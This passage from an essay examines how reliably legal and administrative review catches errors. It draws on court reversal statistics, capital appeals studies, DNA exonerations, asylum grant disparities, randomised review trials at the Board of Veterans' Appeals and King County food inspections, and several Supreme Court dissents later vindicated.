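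The Supreme Court's rate is far higher. The *Harvard Law Review*'s annual count, *The Statistics* (2025), lists 59 cases from lower courts that the justices decided with full opinions in the 2024–25 term. They reversed 31, affirmed 15 and vacated 13. Vacating a ruling cancels it, usually so that the lower court can decide again. The justices thus set aside 75 percent of the rulings, close to the average of 71.4 percent since 2007 reported in Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*.

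| What is counted | Share set aside |
|---|---|
| Courts of appeals, official rate | 7.9% |
| Courts of appeals, only appeals affirmed or reversed | 10.5% |
| Supreme Court, cases with full opinions | 75% |
| Supreme Court, adding cases decided by brief order | 89% |
| Supreme Court, as a share of all petitions it considered | 3% |

### Why the Supreme Court reverses most of what it hears

The courts of appeals have to decide the appeals brought to them, but the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear. In the 2024–25 term, the justices accepted 68 of the 4,021 petitions they considered. Prisoners and others too poor to pay the filing fee sent 2,652 of those petitions, and the justices accepted four of these.

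A Supreme Court justice who thinks the lower court got a case right has little reason to spend months on it, unless other courts have decided the same question differently. The Court therefore mostly hears cases in which several justices already doubt the ruling. If the justices received 4,000 petitions, took 60 and reversed in 45, they might disagree with 50 of the 4,000 rulings or with 2,000, so the 75 percent reversal rate wouldn't show how many they thought were wrong. In *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All*, the legal writer David Lat reports from a study of Supreme Court advocates that lawyers presume a ruling will stand in the courts of appeals, but presume it will be reversed once the Supreme Court has taken the case. State courts that choose their own cases show the same pattern. The Texas Supreme Court affirmed only 24.2 percent of the time in its 2025–26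 term, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

Ranking lower courts by reversal rate is therefore close to meaningless. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) reports a reversal rate of 100 percent for the Fourth Circuit, the court of appeals that wrongly reversed Phyllis Anderson's victory in the 1980s. The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in all eight of the cases it reviewed, but the Fourth Circuit decides about 2,400 cases a year.

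Many of the rulings that the justices set aside were not mistakes when the lower court made them. In the 2024–25 term, the justices vacated 73 rulings by brief order, without a full opinion. They usually do this after deciding a similar case, so that the lower court can apply the new decision. The 73 can therefore include rulings that faithfully followed the old rule.

Changes in the reversal rate over time are just as hard to interpret. One commentator on SCOTUSblog makes Jackson's point about finality, but adds that frequent reversals of one circuit do reveal its ideological distance from the justices. The Ninth Circuit was to their left when it was the one usually reversed, and the Fifth Circuit is now to their right. In July 2026, Overley's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reported that the justices had found fault with circuit judges less often that term.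 The lawyers it quoted thought that circuit judges were becoming better attuned to the conservative majority, as Shavell's model predicts for judges who fear reversal. The rate would fall whether the judges' decisions had become more accurate or the judges had only become more obedient.

The justices also change how often they reverse rulings summarily, meaning without full written arguments or a hearing. Lawyers associate summary reversals with obvious mistakes. *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, by the law professor Steve Vladeck, counts eight in the term by June 2026, after two in the whole of the previous term and none in the one before. Obvious mistakes probably didn't multiply that fast. Vladeck thinks the increase reflects how the justices see their role, and notes that they have not explained it.

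Selection also affects the courts of appeals, but in the opposite direction. In the example built on Shavell's model, where wronged parties brought two thirds of the appeals, a careful reviewer reversed 63 percent of the time, whereas the real rate is about 8 percent. Trial judges may be right much more often than the example assumed. But a defendant who faces ten years in prison and has a government-paid lawyer will probably appeal even a correct conviction, and many such appeals would lower the rate however many mistakes trial judges made. Appeals courts must also defer to findings of fact, which lowers the rate further. The records are consistent with any mixture of these explanations.

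### Death sentences, 1973 to 1995

American courts review death sentences more thoroughly than anything else they decide, so these cases may show what thorough review finds. For *A Broken System* (2000), James Liebman, Jeffrey Fagan and Valerie West gathered the results of 4,578 state capital appeals and of later stages of review. They concluded that courts had found serious error in 68 percent of the death sentences that went through full review.

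The study counted an error as serious if it led a court to throw out the conviction or the death sentence. Courts generally do this only if the defence objected in time and the error could have changed the result, so the count leaves out every mistake that a court called harmless. The count also relies entirely on the reviewing judges' decisions, so if they threw out a sound sentence, the study still recorded a serious error at the trial.

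A condemned prisoner could have three rounds of review. On direct appeal, the state's high court checked the trial record. In state post-conviction proceedings, the prisoner could bring new evidence, for example that his lawyer had never looked for witnesses. He could then ask a federal judge for habeas corpus, which Justice Jackson thought federal judges used too freely. The table applies the study's rate for each round to 100 death sentences.

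| Round of review | Share of the sentences reviewed that courts set aside | Out of 100 original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 41% | 41 |
| State post-conviction | 10% | 6 |
| Federal habeas corpus | 40% | 21 |
| Sentences left standing | | 32 |

The 68 percent combines the rates from three rounds of review, but nobody followed the same prisoners through all three. The groups differed because review took so long that the sentences in federal court were mostly older than those on direct appeal.

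Liebman and his colleagues wrote that capital trials produced so many mistakes that it took three inspections to catch them, which left grave doubt about whether the courts caught them all. The most common errors in the post-conviction cases were badly incompetent defence lawyering and the withholding of evidence by police or prosecutors, which are plain mistakes rather than close constitutional questions.

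Paul Cassell, a law professor who later became a federal judge, answered in the *Wall Street Journal* that the study had found no case in which a state had executed an innocent person. He took the high rate as evidence of caution. He also objected that the study counted a sentence as an error even if a court later reimposed it. In *Capital Appeals Revisited* (2000), Barry Latzer and James Cauthen made the narrower criticism that most of the reversals concerned only the choice of death over prison. They estimated that courts had overturned about 27 percent of the convictions.

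Retrial outcomes offer a partial check on the reversals. The study traced 301 prisoners whose death sentences were overturned at the state post-conviction stage. On retrial, 82 percent were not sentenced to death again, including 7 percent who were found not guilty of the capital crime. If the reversals had mostly rested on technicalities, more second juries would probably have reached the same result as the first. But prosecutors sometimes settle for a life sentence because witnesses have died or a new trial would cost too much, so these difficulties may explain some of the 82 percent.

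The 40 percent in federal court is harder to reconcile with Cassell's view. State judges had looked at those sentences once or twice and let them stand. Either the state judges missed a great deal, or federal judges had a different idea of what the Constitution requires, which is the explanation Jackson would have given. Later events suggest that the rules of review mattered a lot. In 1996 Congress told federal judges to respect a state court's ruling unless it was unreasonable. In *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts* (2007), Nancy King, Fred Cheesman and Brian Ostrom studied capital cases filed between 2000 and 2002 and found that prisoners won about one in eight of those that had finished. Defence lawyers had improved in some states by then, and the two studies did not cover the same courts, but trials and state appeals are unlikely to have improved enough in a few years to explain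 a fall from 40 percent to 12.

So I don't think the 68 percent can settle the argument.

A high reversal rate could result from bad trials and good reviewers, or from tolerable trials and reviewers who set a very high bar. To know which, we would have to know which prisoners were guilty and which of the guilty deserved to die. There is no agreed answer about who deserved to die, but there sometimes is one about guilt.

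### People later cleared by DNA

DNA testing gave researchers a way to check the verdicts in a small group of criminal cases. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the records of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA evidence after conviction. Nearly all had been in prison for rape, murder or both, and the sample included 14 death penalty cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Study Examines Causes of Wrongful Convictions*. Garrett could then examine what the appeals courts had done with these convictions before anyone knew the DNA results.

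Courts had issued written rulings in 133 of the 200 cases and had reversed the conviction in 18 of those, or 14 percent. About half of the reversals related to the evidence of guilt, Garrett told the University of Virginia, where he taught. The rest concerned other faults in the trial.

A reversal rate of 14 percent could still be a good sign if courts reversed the convictions of guilty people much less often. To check, Garrett matched 121 of the cases, none with a death sentence, to 121 similar rape and murder convictions in which no DNA test had cleared anyone. Courts had reversed 11 convictions in the innocent group and 12 in the comparison group. The difference is not statistically significant, according to PoliSciData, a statistics site that reworks the comparison. In the death penalty cases, courts reversed 7 of the 12 with written rulings, roughly the rate that Liebman and his colleagues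 found for death sentences in general.

This counts against Shavell's model, at least in serious criminal cases, because the model works only if wronged people win on appeal more often than people who deserved to lose.

With only 121 cases on each side, though, the true difference could be about seven percentage points in either direction. The way people entered the sample also understates how often courts reversed the convictions of innocent people. An innocent man who won his appeal and was freed had no reason to seek a DNA test years later, so he would not be among the 200. If 17 such men were missing, the reversal rate for the innocent would be 20 percent, twice that of the comparison group. The study is strong evidence that appeals missed many innocent people, but weaker evidence that they could not detect innocence at all.

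The reasons appeals missed these errors are fairly clear. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped to convict nearly four fifths of the 200, and others had been convicted on faulty forensic evidence, false confessions or the testimony of informants. Juries had believed this evidence. On appeal, judges ask whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, and one confident eyewitness is usually enough to meet that test. The judges do not question the witness again, and because they mostly stay within the trial record, they have no way to find out that someone else was the attacker.

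Garrett found that most of the prisoners did not challenge the evidence that had wrongly convicted them or claim to be innocent, and courts granted hardly any of the claims that the others made. Innocence is not by itself an established ground for a federal court to free someone after a fair trial, so a sensible lawyer would focus on a faulty jury instruction instead. Like Shavell's losing parties, these prisoners knew that the court was wrong, but the rules gave them little opportunity to use that knowledge.

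The harmless error rule also kept courts from correcting wrongful convictions. In about a third of the cases, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *DNA Testing Marks Beginning of a New Civil Rights Movement*, appeals courts agreed that the trial had been unfair but held that the errors had not affected the finding of guilt. Judges had to weigh the rest of the evidence to decide this, but that evidence often included a mistaken witness's testimony or a false confession, which made the other errors seem more harmless when it looked strong.

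### Judges who disagree about the same kind of case

Most decisions can't be checked with anything like a DNA test. Comparing judges who handle similar cases can still show that some decisions must be wrong, though not which ones.

Asylum cases suit this method well. An applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, decides the claim. Courts generally assign these cases without regard to their merits, so judges in the same court should receive similar mixtures of strong and weak claims. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 such decisions in *Refugee Roulette*. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of their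 cases and male judges in 37 percent.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, returned to the question in *Asylum* (2016) with data up to 2014. It adjusted for differences between applicants, such as nationality and whether they had a lawyer. For a typical applicant already facing deportation, the estimated chance of asylum still varied by 57 percentage points from one judge to another.

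Gaps like these imply a minimum error rate. Suppose two judges have similar caseloads, but one grants 20 percent of applications and the other grants 60 percent. If both decided the same 100 cases at those rates, the second would grant at least 40 applications that the first denied. If each case has one right answer, one of the judges is wrong in each of those 40 cases. Together they make at least 40 errors in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 20 percent.

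The same result follows from an inequality. Let t be the share of applicants who deserve asylum and g the share to whom a judge grants it. The judge must be wrong in at least a share |g − t| of her cases, because she has granted too many or too few by that amount. If two judges grant asylum at rates of 20 and 60 percent, their minimum error rates add up to 40 percent for any t between those rates, and to more for any t outside them. The legal scholar Joshua Fischman develops bounds of this kind in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014).

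We can't tell from the bound which judge is wrong. If 20 percent of applicants deserve asylum, the strict judge could be perfect and the lenient one wrong in 40 percent of her cases. If 60 percent deserve it, the reverse could be true. For the two Miami judges, the average error rate on Colombian cases must be at least 41.5 percent, which is at best slightly better than tossing a coin. Those two were extremes, and the minimum is lower for a whole court. If five judges grant 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, their average error rate must be at least 12 percent.

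Unequal caseloads lower the bound by the difference in the two judges' shares of good claims. If the strict judge hears more applicants who are in detention and have no lawyer, for example, the share with good claims might be 10 percentage points lower in her caseload. The two judges' error rates would then have to add up to at least 30 percent instead of 40, for an average of at least 15. Unequal caseloads would explain the whole gap only if that share were 40 points lower in her caseload.

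The bound can miss almost any amount of error. Two judges who each grant asylum in 40 percent of cases have no gap between their grant rates, but they could disagree in as many as 80 cases out of 100 if they chose different people. Judges who agree in every case may also share a mistake. If the Justice Department ordered both Miami judges to deny every Colombian, the gap between them would close, but they would wrongly deny everyone who deserved asylum. Consistency tests of AI models have the same limit.

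Appeals did not clearly even out the differences between judges. *Refugee Roulette* compared the federal courts of appeals, which can send an asylum case back to the immigration authorities. In 2004 and 2005, the Fourth Circuit did so in about 2 percent of cases and the Seventh Circuit in about 36 percent. These courts review different immigration judges, so their caseloads differ and the bound doesn't apply directly. But an applicant who drew a harsh judge was much more likely to get a second chance in the Seventh Circuit than in the Fourth.

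This arithmetic assumes that each case has one right answer. That is often plausible in asylum cases, since many depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth. Others depend on how much danger makes a fear "well-founded", and the law gives no exact figure. If Hart was right that legal rules are uncertain at the edges, two judges could disagree about such a case without either being wrong. Suppose that 15 of the 100 cases have no single right answer. The two judges must then have made at least 25 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 12.5 percent. If 40 or more cases are like this, the bound falls to zero, and the gap no longer proves that either judge made a mistake. The applicants would still have grounds for complaint, because whether they could stay in the country would depend on which judge they drew.

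## Randomised tests of review inside government agencies

Losing parties choose which decisions to appeal, so court records can't show how the same decisions would have turned out without review. A randomised test can, because decisions are picked for review at random and compared with the rest. Two American agencies have used random selection in this way, one for decisions about veterans' benefits and the other for restaurant inspections. Review made no detectable difference to the benefits decisions, but it noticeably changed how the inspectors worked.

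### A lottery for draft decisions

When the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs denies a claim, usually for disability compensation, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the same department. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the Board's 90 or so judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, or more than two per judge every working day. Even so, it reports, a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve.

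In 1998 the Board began sending a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff lawyers for review. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before it was issued. The program was meant to measure how accurate the decisions were and to reduce the number that the court sent back.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to find out whether the program worked, and reported the results in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. Because drafts were chosen for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions involved much the same mixture of judges, veterans and claims, so any difference between them too large to be chance must come from the review. If supervisors had instead picked the drafts that looked doubtful, the court might have remanded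 the reviewed decisions more often than the others even if review had improved them.

Ho and colleagues report "precise estimates" showing that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. A rough calculation shows how small an effect a study of this size could detect. Suppose the lawyers read 5 percent of 600,000 drafts and veterans appealed 8 percent of all decisions, close to the share the Board reported in 2023. Chance would then rarely produce a gap of more than a third of a percentage point between the appeal rates of reviewed and unreviewed decisions, or of more than two percentage points between the shares of those appeals that ended in a remand. The study would almost certainly have detected a drop in remands from 75 to 70 percent of appeals.

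The comparison would miss any benefit that improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. If judges could not tell which drafts the lawyers would read, they may have taken more care with every draft, as in Shavell's model of the threat of appeal. A judge who learned something from a memorandum could also have applied it to later cases. The court kept remanding most of the decisions that reached it, so a large benefit of this kind seems unlikely, but nobody knows what the remand rate would have been without the program.

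### Why the lawyers found so little

For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, meaning that the reviewing lawyers had found no error in them. But SIEPR reports that the court remanded nearly three quarters of the cleared decisions that veterans appealed.

Both figures can be true. Out of 100 cleared decisions, veterans might appeal 8 and the court might remand 6 of those, so 94 would never be sent back. The 92 unappealed decisions weren't necessarily right, since some veterans had no reason to appeal because they had won, and others may have had no lawyer or given up.

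Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, suggest that a better way to test reviewers is to check whether decisions they cleared do better on appeal than decisions they never saw. The drafts that the Board's lawyers read did no better as a group than the rest, and the lawyers cleared more than nine in ten of the drafts they read, so the cleared decisions can't have done much better.

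A lenient standard explains much of this. SIEPR's account describes the Board's way of counting errors as extremely deferential, and reviewers who seldom find errors have little chance to change anything. Suppose the lawyers wrote a memorandum on 7 percent of the drafts they read, and veterans would have appealed those decisions at the usual rate of 8 percent. Even if the memoranda had prevented all of those appeals, that would be only about one appeal for every 180 drafts reviewed.

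The Board had once counted mistakes of format as errors, though they would never lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) complained that this made the Board's decisions look less accurate than they were. It calculated that the accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92 percent without format errors. Leaving them out was sensible if the aim was to predict the court's rulings, but the later rate of about 93 percent predicted those rulings poorly, at least for the decisions that veterans appealed.

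Ho and colleagues blame the program's failure on how the Board used the results. They conclude from internal records that the failure was "likely by design", because reporting a high accuracy rate conflicted with correcting errors. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to report on their own performance, and the Board's performance figures affected its funding. Each error the lawyers flagged gave a judge the chance to fix a decision but also lowered the reported accuracy rate. If the lawyers had faulted drafts as often as the court faulted the cleared decisions that reached it, the Board would have had to report an accuracy rate of about 25 percent. That figure would probably be too low, since veterans are more likely to appeal weak decisions, but it shows how much the Board stood to lose from stricter review.

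David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had run the review office, said the Board was using some of its most talented lawyers to produce "an essentially arbitrary number". Ho and Marcus add in an opinion piece, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, that the program gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful way to judge it.

Measuring accuracy and correcting errors also require different samples. An agency needs a random sample of decisions to estimate its accuracy rate, but the formal models suggest that reviewers correct more errors when they concentrate on decisions that somebody has reason to doubt.

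The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that review had no effect. Drafts were selected at random for the lawyers to read, but nobody randomly assigned lawyers strict or lenient standards, or tried the program without a published accuracy rate. For the explanation, Ho and colleagues had to rely on documents and interviews, and Ames had come to doubt the program while he ran it.

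In 2010 the department's general counsel also questioned the accuracy rate because the court was remanding so many decisions. In 2017 about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence, blaming higher production quotas, inadequate training and mismanagement. Quotas and poor training could lead to bad decisions even with honest reviewers, but they don't explain why the reviewers cleared so many of those decisions.

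### The auditors return

GAO examined the Board's reviews again after the study came out, and Curda (2023) presented the results to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*. The Board was now sampling about 300 drafts a month, and its lawyers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable". A lawyer who found one had to persuade most of the team and its chief before a memorandum went to the judge. The judge could ignore it, and nobody tracked whether judges made the corrections.

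In the 2022 fiscal year, the lawyers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under a new appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent, just under the Board's target of 92. The court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO could not verify the rates for those years.

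About three quarters of the court's reasons for remand were that the Board had not adequately explained its decision. Board officials told GAO that the standard for an adequate explanation was subjective. They also pointed out that the court reverses only one or two dozen Board decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. In most remands, the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agree to send the case back, and the court's clerk approves the agreement without a judge ruling on the case.

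The Board has a point, because a remand for poor reasoning doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. But it usually means that the department's own lawyers chose not to defend the decision as the judge had written it. Court officials told GAO that when the department agrees to a remand, it generally admits that it made a legal or factual error or needs more information. It may agree to some remands just because they cost less than litigating, but this probably doesn't explain most of a remand rate above 80 percent.

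GAO also asked the Board to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board refused, saying that judges must be independent and that results should vary with the facts. GAO agreed that judges must be independent, but said large differences between them could be a sign of a shared misunderstanding of the law or of a judge who needs training. The Board accepted GAO's other three recommendations, at least in principle: to write down how it calculates the accuracy rate, to track whether judges correct errors, and to study why errors occur. GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* later listed all four recommendations as open.

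### Food inspectors in pairs

Inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, oversee about 11,000 food establishments, according to *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. The federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, and the county's inspectors often cited the same condition differently. One inspector quoted in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, had thought that he and his colleagues knew the code, and he called comparing assessments with them a "wake-up call".

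*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial that Ho ran with the county. The trial randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to peer review. According to Stanford Law School, each of them spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns conducting the inspections, and each scored the violations independently. Staff also met in weekly huddles. The department tracked which rules inspectors disagreed about most and used those rules as training material, even when it wasn't clear who was right.

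Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the two groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations they detected and scored by 17 to 19 percent. A colleague's presence can't explain the increase, because the comparison didn't include the joint visits. Differences between inspectors also appeared to shrink. Ho and Elias, who worked in the county's food program, told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

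The inspectors became more alike, but that doesn't prove they became more accurate. Suppose one inspector finds two violations in a kitchen and another finds six, and after peer review the first finds five and the second still finds six. If there were six, their combined error has fallen from four to one. If there were only two, it has risen from four to seven, because the careful inspector has picked up the other's habit of citing too many violations.

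More likely, the reluctant inspectors had been missing real violations. An inspector can easily overlook a warm refrigerator but is unlikely to imagine one. Research on other kinds of inspection also finds that officials miss a lot. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors whose detection rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 60 percent. Still, the trial counted citations, and a fully informed inspector might reject some of the additional ones.

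The trial was also smaller than its 28,000 inspections make it look, because it randomly assigned inspectors to groups, and there were far fewer inspectors than inspections. A few unusually strict inspectors in one group could therefore affect the result more than a few unusual decisions could at the Board. But inspectors in the same department talk to each other, so some of the lessons may have reached the comparison group and made the effect look smaller.

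### Comparing the two programs

Comparing the two programs doesn't show that colleagues make better reviewers than staff lawyers, because the programs differed in nearly every other way too.

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | King County |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | Full-time staff lawyers | Fellow inspectors, taking turns |
| Amount of review | One check of 5–10% of drafts | One day a week for 16 weeks |
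| How they judged | Looked for legal errors in the judge's draft | Scored the same premises independently |
| Exchange of reasons | Memorandum to the judge if they found an error | Compared assessments and met weekly |
| What the agency wanted | A high accuracy rate and fewer remands | More consistent inspections |
| What chance selected | Draft decisions | Inspectors |
| What the study measured | Later appeals and remands | Violations cited on solo inspections |

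The last two rows matter most because they show that the trials tested different effects of review. The Board's trial could show whether review improved the decisions that the lawyers read, but not whether it made judges better at their job. Even if the judges had learned a great deal from the Board's memoranda, the trial would have missed it. The food trial tested whether inspectors did their job differently after working with colleagues. It would have found no effect if the inspectors had corrected each other on joint visits and then gone back to their old habits.

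Exchanging reasons may well have helped. An inspector in King County could explain why she had marked something down and hear why her colleague had not. Judges at the Board usually heard only about errors, so when they heard nothing, they couldn't tell whether the lawyers had approved a draft or never seen it. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend telling judges about good decisions as well as bad ones.

They also give an example from the Social Security Administration, which had learned by the early 2000s that remands did little to change its judges' behavior. The agency later let judges challenge the remands they received. The reviewer has to answer the judge's objection, and if they still disagree, a panel of two managers from each side considers the dispute. Participants think this has improved relations between judges and reviewers, but no one has run a randomised test of whether it improves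 decisions.

Independent scoring could be just as important. Someone who reads a finished draft starts from the judge's answer and may accept it too readily, especially if the standard already favors the judge. The food inspectors each had to reach their own view. The difference may instead come from incentives, since the Board had a published rate to protect, or from the amount of review. A day a week with a colleague is a lot of training, and almost any program that intensive might change how people work.

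Two trials can't separate these possibilities. An agency could do so by randomly assigning some reviewers to read a draft and others to decide the case before seeing the draft, then having half of each group discuss their reasons with the judge. It could also keep the results of some reviews out of the published accuracy rate. Researchers would need to follow both the reviewed cases and the same judges' later decisions.

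### Detailed rules and open questions

Both agencies make thousands of similar decisions under detailed rules, so reviewers can more easily find mistakes that everyone would recognise. Under the Board's new appeals procedure, the most common errors between 2020 and 2022 included sending a case back for unnecessary work and failing to address an issue the veteran had raised. Reviewers can find such errors by comparing the decision with the rules and the file. Where cases are few and unusual, review might well find fewer clear errors, and an experiment would have too few cases to measure a modest effect.

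The Board's trial also depends on the court's judgment, because it counts a decision as bad if the court remanded it. If the court remanded decisions for poor reasons, a program that made decisions more accurate might not reduce remands. But review made no difference to appeals either, and veterans, not the court, decide whether to appeal. The safest conclusion is that the lawyers' checks did not make decisions more acceptable to the veterans or to the court.

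The food trial had no higher court to settle disagreements. When inspectors differed over what a rule meant, they could agree on a common reading without knowing whether it was the best one. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that a group of colleagues can settle on a wrong interpretation and then approve each other's mistakes. For example, health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods to prevent contamination. If every inspector accepts the same distance, restaurants are treated more equally, but someone would have to test the food to find out whether the distance is enough.

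## Four dissents and what became of them

No experiment can show whether a court has read a constitution correctly, but a later court sometimes sides with a judge who dissented. Lawyers call this vindication, and they tend to describe it as the court slowly recognizing that the dissenter was right. A dissent can also prevail because the judges who rejected it have left and a president has replaced them with people who already agreed with it. Four famous U.S. Supreme Court dissents, which are not typical of dissents in general, show how hard it can be to tell whether a dissent prevailed because it persuaded judges or because the judges were replaced.

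### The flag salute

In 1935 the school board of Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled twelve-year-old Lillian Gobitas and her ten-year-old brother William because they would not salute the American flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses and believed that the Bible forbade it. William wrote to the board that he loved his country but loved God more (quoted in Bowman, 2017, *The Flag Salute Cases*). Their father sued and won in two lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the school board in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940). A clerk misspelled the family's name in the court records.

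Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, argued that national security depends on national unity, that judges have no special knowledge of how to foster it, and that exempting the children from the salute would make the Court "the school board for the country". He did not claim that forcing children to salute was wise, but he thought people who disliked the rule should persuade voters and legislators to change it.

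Harlan Fiske Stone was the only dissenter. He wrote that the rule not only restricted speech but also made children declare something they did not believe. He accepted that the government may sometimes override conscience, for example by drafting soldiers. But when a public aim conflicts with a constitutional liberty, he argued, judges must ask whether the government could achieve that aim another way, and a school could teach patriotism through history and civics. He thought Frankfurter's advice to seek a political remedy was no help to a small group that most people disliked. Legislatures usually justify laws against such groups in the name of the public good, he argued, so a court that defers to them on that question leaves these groups unprotected.

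Mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns after the decision, and law reviews criticised it, but West Virginia's board of education copied passages from Frankfurter's opinion into a January 1942 resolution that made the salute compulsory. In June 1942, Hugo Black, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had all joined the *Gobitis* majority, announced that they had been wrong. They did so in a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. City of Opelika*, a case about Witnesses who had sold religious literature without a licence. A federal court in West Virginia soon disregarded *Gobitis*, a decision Bowman calls unusual. Judge John Parker explained that four of the seven justices who had decided *Gobitis* and were still on the Court had now publicly called it unsound.

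The Supreme Court agreed with Stone by six votes to three in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), overturning *Gobitis* after three years. The Court hardly ever overturns a precedent that quickly, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*. Robert Jackson, who later called the justices infallible only because they were final, wrote the opinion. He quoted Stone on teaching history but went further. In *Gobitis*, the Court had assumed that a state could generally require the flag salute, and had considered only whether religious children deserved an exemption. Jackson held that no official could make anyone, religious or not, profess a belief. To Frankfurter's point about voters, he replied that a bill of rights exists to put some subjects beyond the reach of majorities.

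Black and Douglas wrote that they had joined *Gobitis* because they were reluctant to make the Constitution a rigid bar to state regulation. "Long reflection" had convinced them that the principle was sound but they had applied it wrongly. Murphy also attributed his change of mind to reflection, and none of the three pointed to a new fact.

Frankfurter, now in dissent, pointed out that the Court had considered compulsory salutes five times before, and that all thirteen justices who took part had at some point found nothing unconstitutional in them. Stone was one of them, because the Court had unanimously rejected the first four challenges. If so many judges had accepted the rule, Frankfurter argued, nobody could call legislators unreasonable for adopting it. This is a strong argument if the Court should ask whether a reasonable legislator could have passed the law, much as an appeals court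 asks whether a trial judge's finding was plausible. Jackson thought the justices had to decide the matter afresh. On that view, the thirteen earlier votes show only that the question was hard.

Frankfurter also asked why anyone should expect the new rule to last, since it depended on "the deciding shift of opinion of two Justices". Three had shifted, but the vote was six to three, so any two of them could have changed the result by voting the other way.

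The reversal required new justices as well as changed minds. Two members of the *Gobitis* majority had left by 1943, and Jackson and Wiley Rutledge had joined the Court. If Black, Douglas and Murphy had kept their old views, the salute would have survived by six votes to three. If they had changed their minds but the two departed justices had stayed and voted as before, it would have survived by five to four.

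The dissent in the licence case prevailed because a justice was replaced, without anyone changing their mind. The Jackson List's *Court Now Constituted* (2019) gives the vote in June 1942: Jackson, James Byrnes and three others upheld the convictions, while Stone, Black, Douglas and Murphy dissented. Byrnes resigned that October and Rutledge took his seat. The justices reheard the case in March 1943, during the two days they set aside for the Witnesses' cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Opelika* (1943), they threw out the convictions by five to four. The parties and the law were the same, and the other eight justices voted as they had the year before.

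### A lawyer for people who cannot pay

A week before the first *Opelika* decision, the Court had ruled against Smith Betts, an unemployed farmhand whom Maryland had charged with robbery. Betts could not afford a lawyer and asked the trial judge to appoint one. The judge refused because the county appointed lawyers only in murder and rape cases. Betts questioned the witnesses himself and was convicted and sentenced to eight years in prison.

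The Sixth Amendment to the Constitution guarantees a lawyer in federal criminal trials. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the justices had to decide whether state courts must also provide one to a defendant who cannot pay. Owen Roberts, writing for a majority of six, said state courts had to do so only if the trial would otherwise be unfair in the circumstances. Betts was 43, of ordinary intelligence and had been in a criminal court before, so Roberts thought he could look after his own interests.

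Black dissented, again with Douglas and Murphy. He believed that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking away liberty without "due process of law", made the Sixth Amendment binding on them. He knew that most of his colleagues rejected that theory, so he added an argument that did not depend on it. A trial without a lawyer, he argued, puts an innocent man in greater danger of conviction merely because he is poor, which is unfair by any ordinary standard. He also attached a survey of state law, counting 35 states that already required judges to appoint lawyers in serious cases.

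For the next two decades, judges looked for "special circumstances", such as a defendant's youth or a complicated charge, that made a lawyer necessary. The test was inherently flawed because appeals judges had to work out whether a lawyer would have made a difference from the record of a trial in which the defendant had none. That record would not contain the objections he did not know how to raise or the witnesses he did not think to call.

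In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court took up a handwritten petition from Clarence Gideon, whom Florida had imprisoned for breaking into a poolroom. The justices asked both sides to argue whether *Betts* should stand. Twenty-two states urged the Court to overrule it, although the change would cost them money, and only two supported Florida. All nine justices voted for Gideon, and Black wrote the opinion. He reasoned that *Betts* had broken with the Court's earlier decisions and that overruling it restored the older law. Gideon was retried, this time with a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

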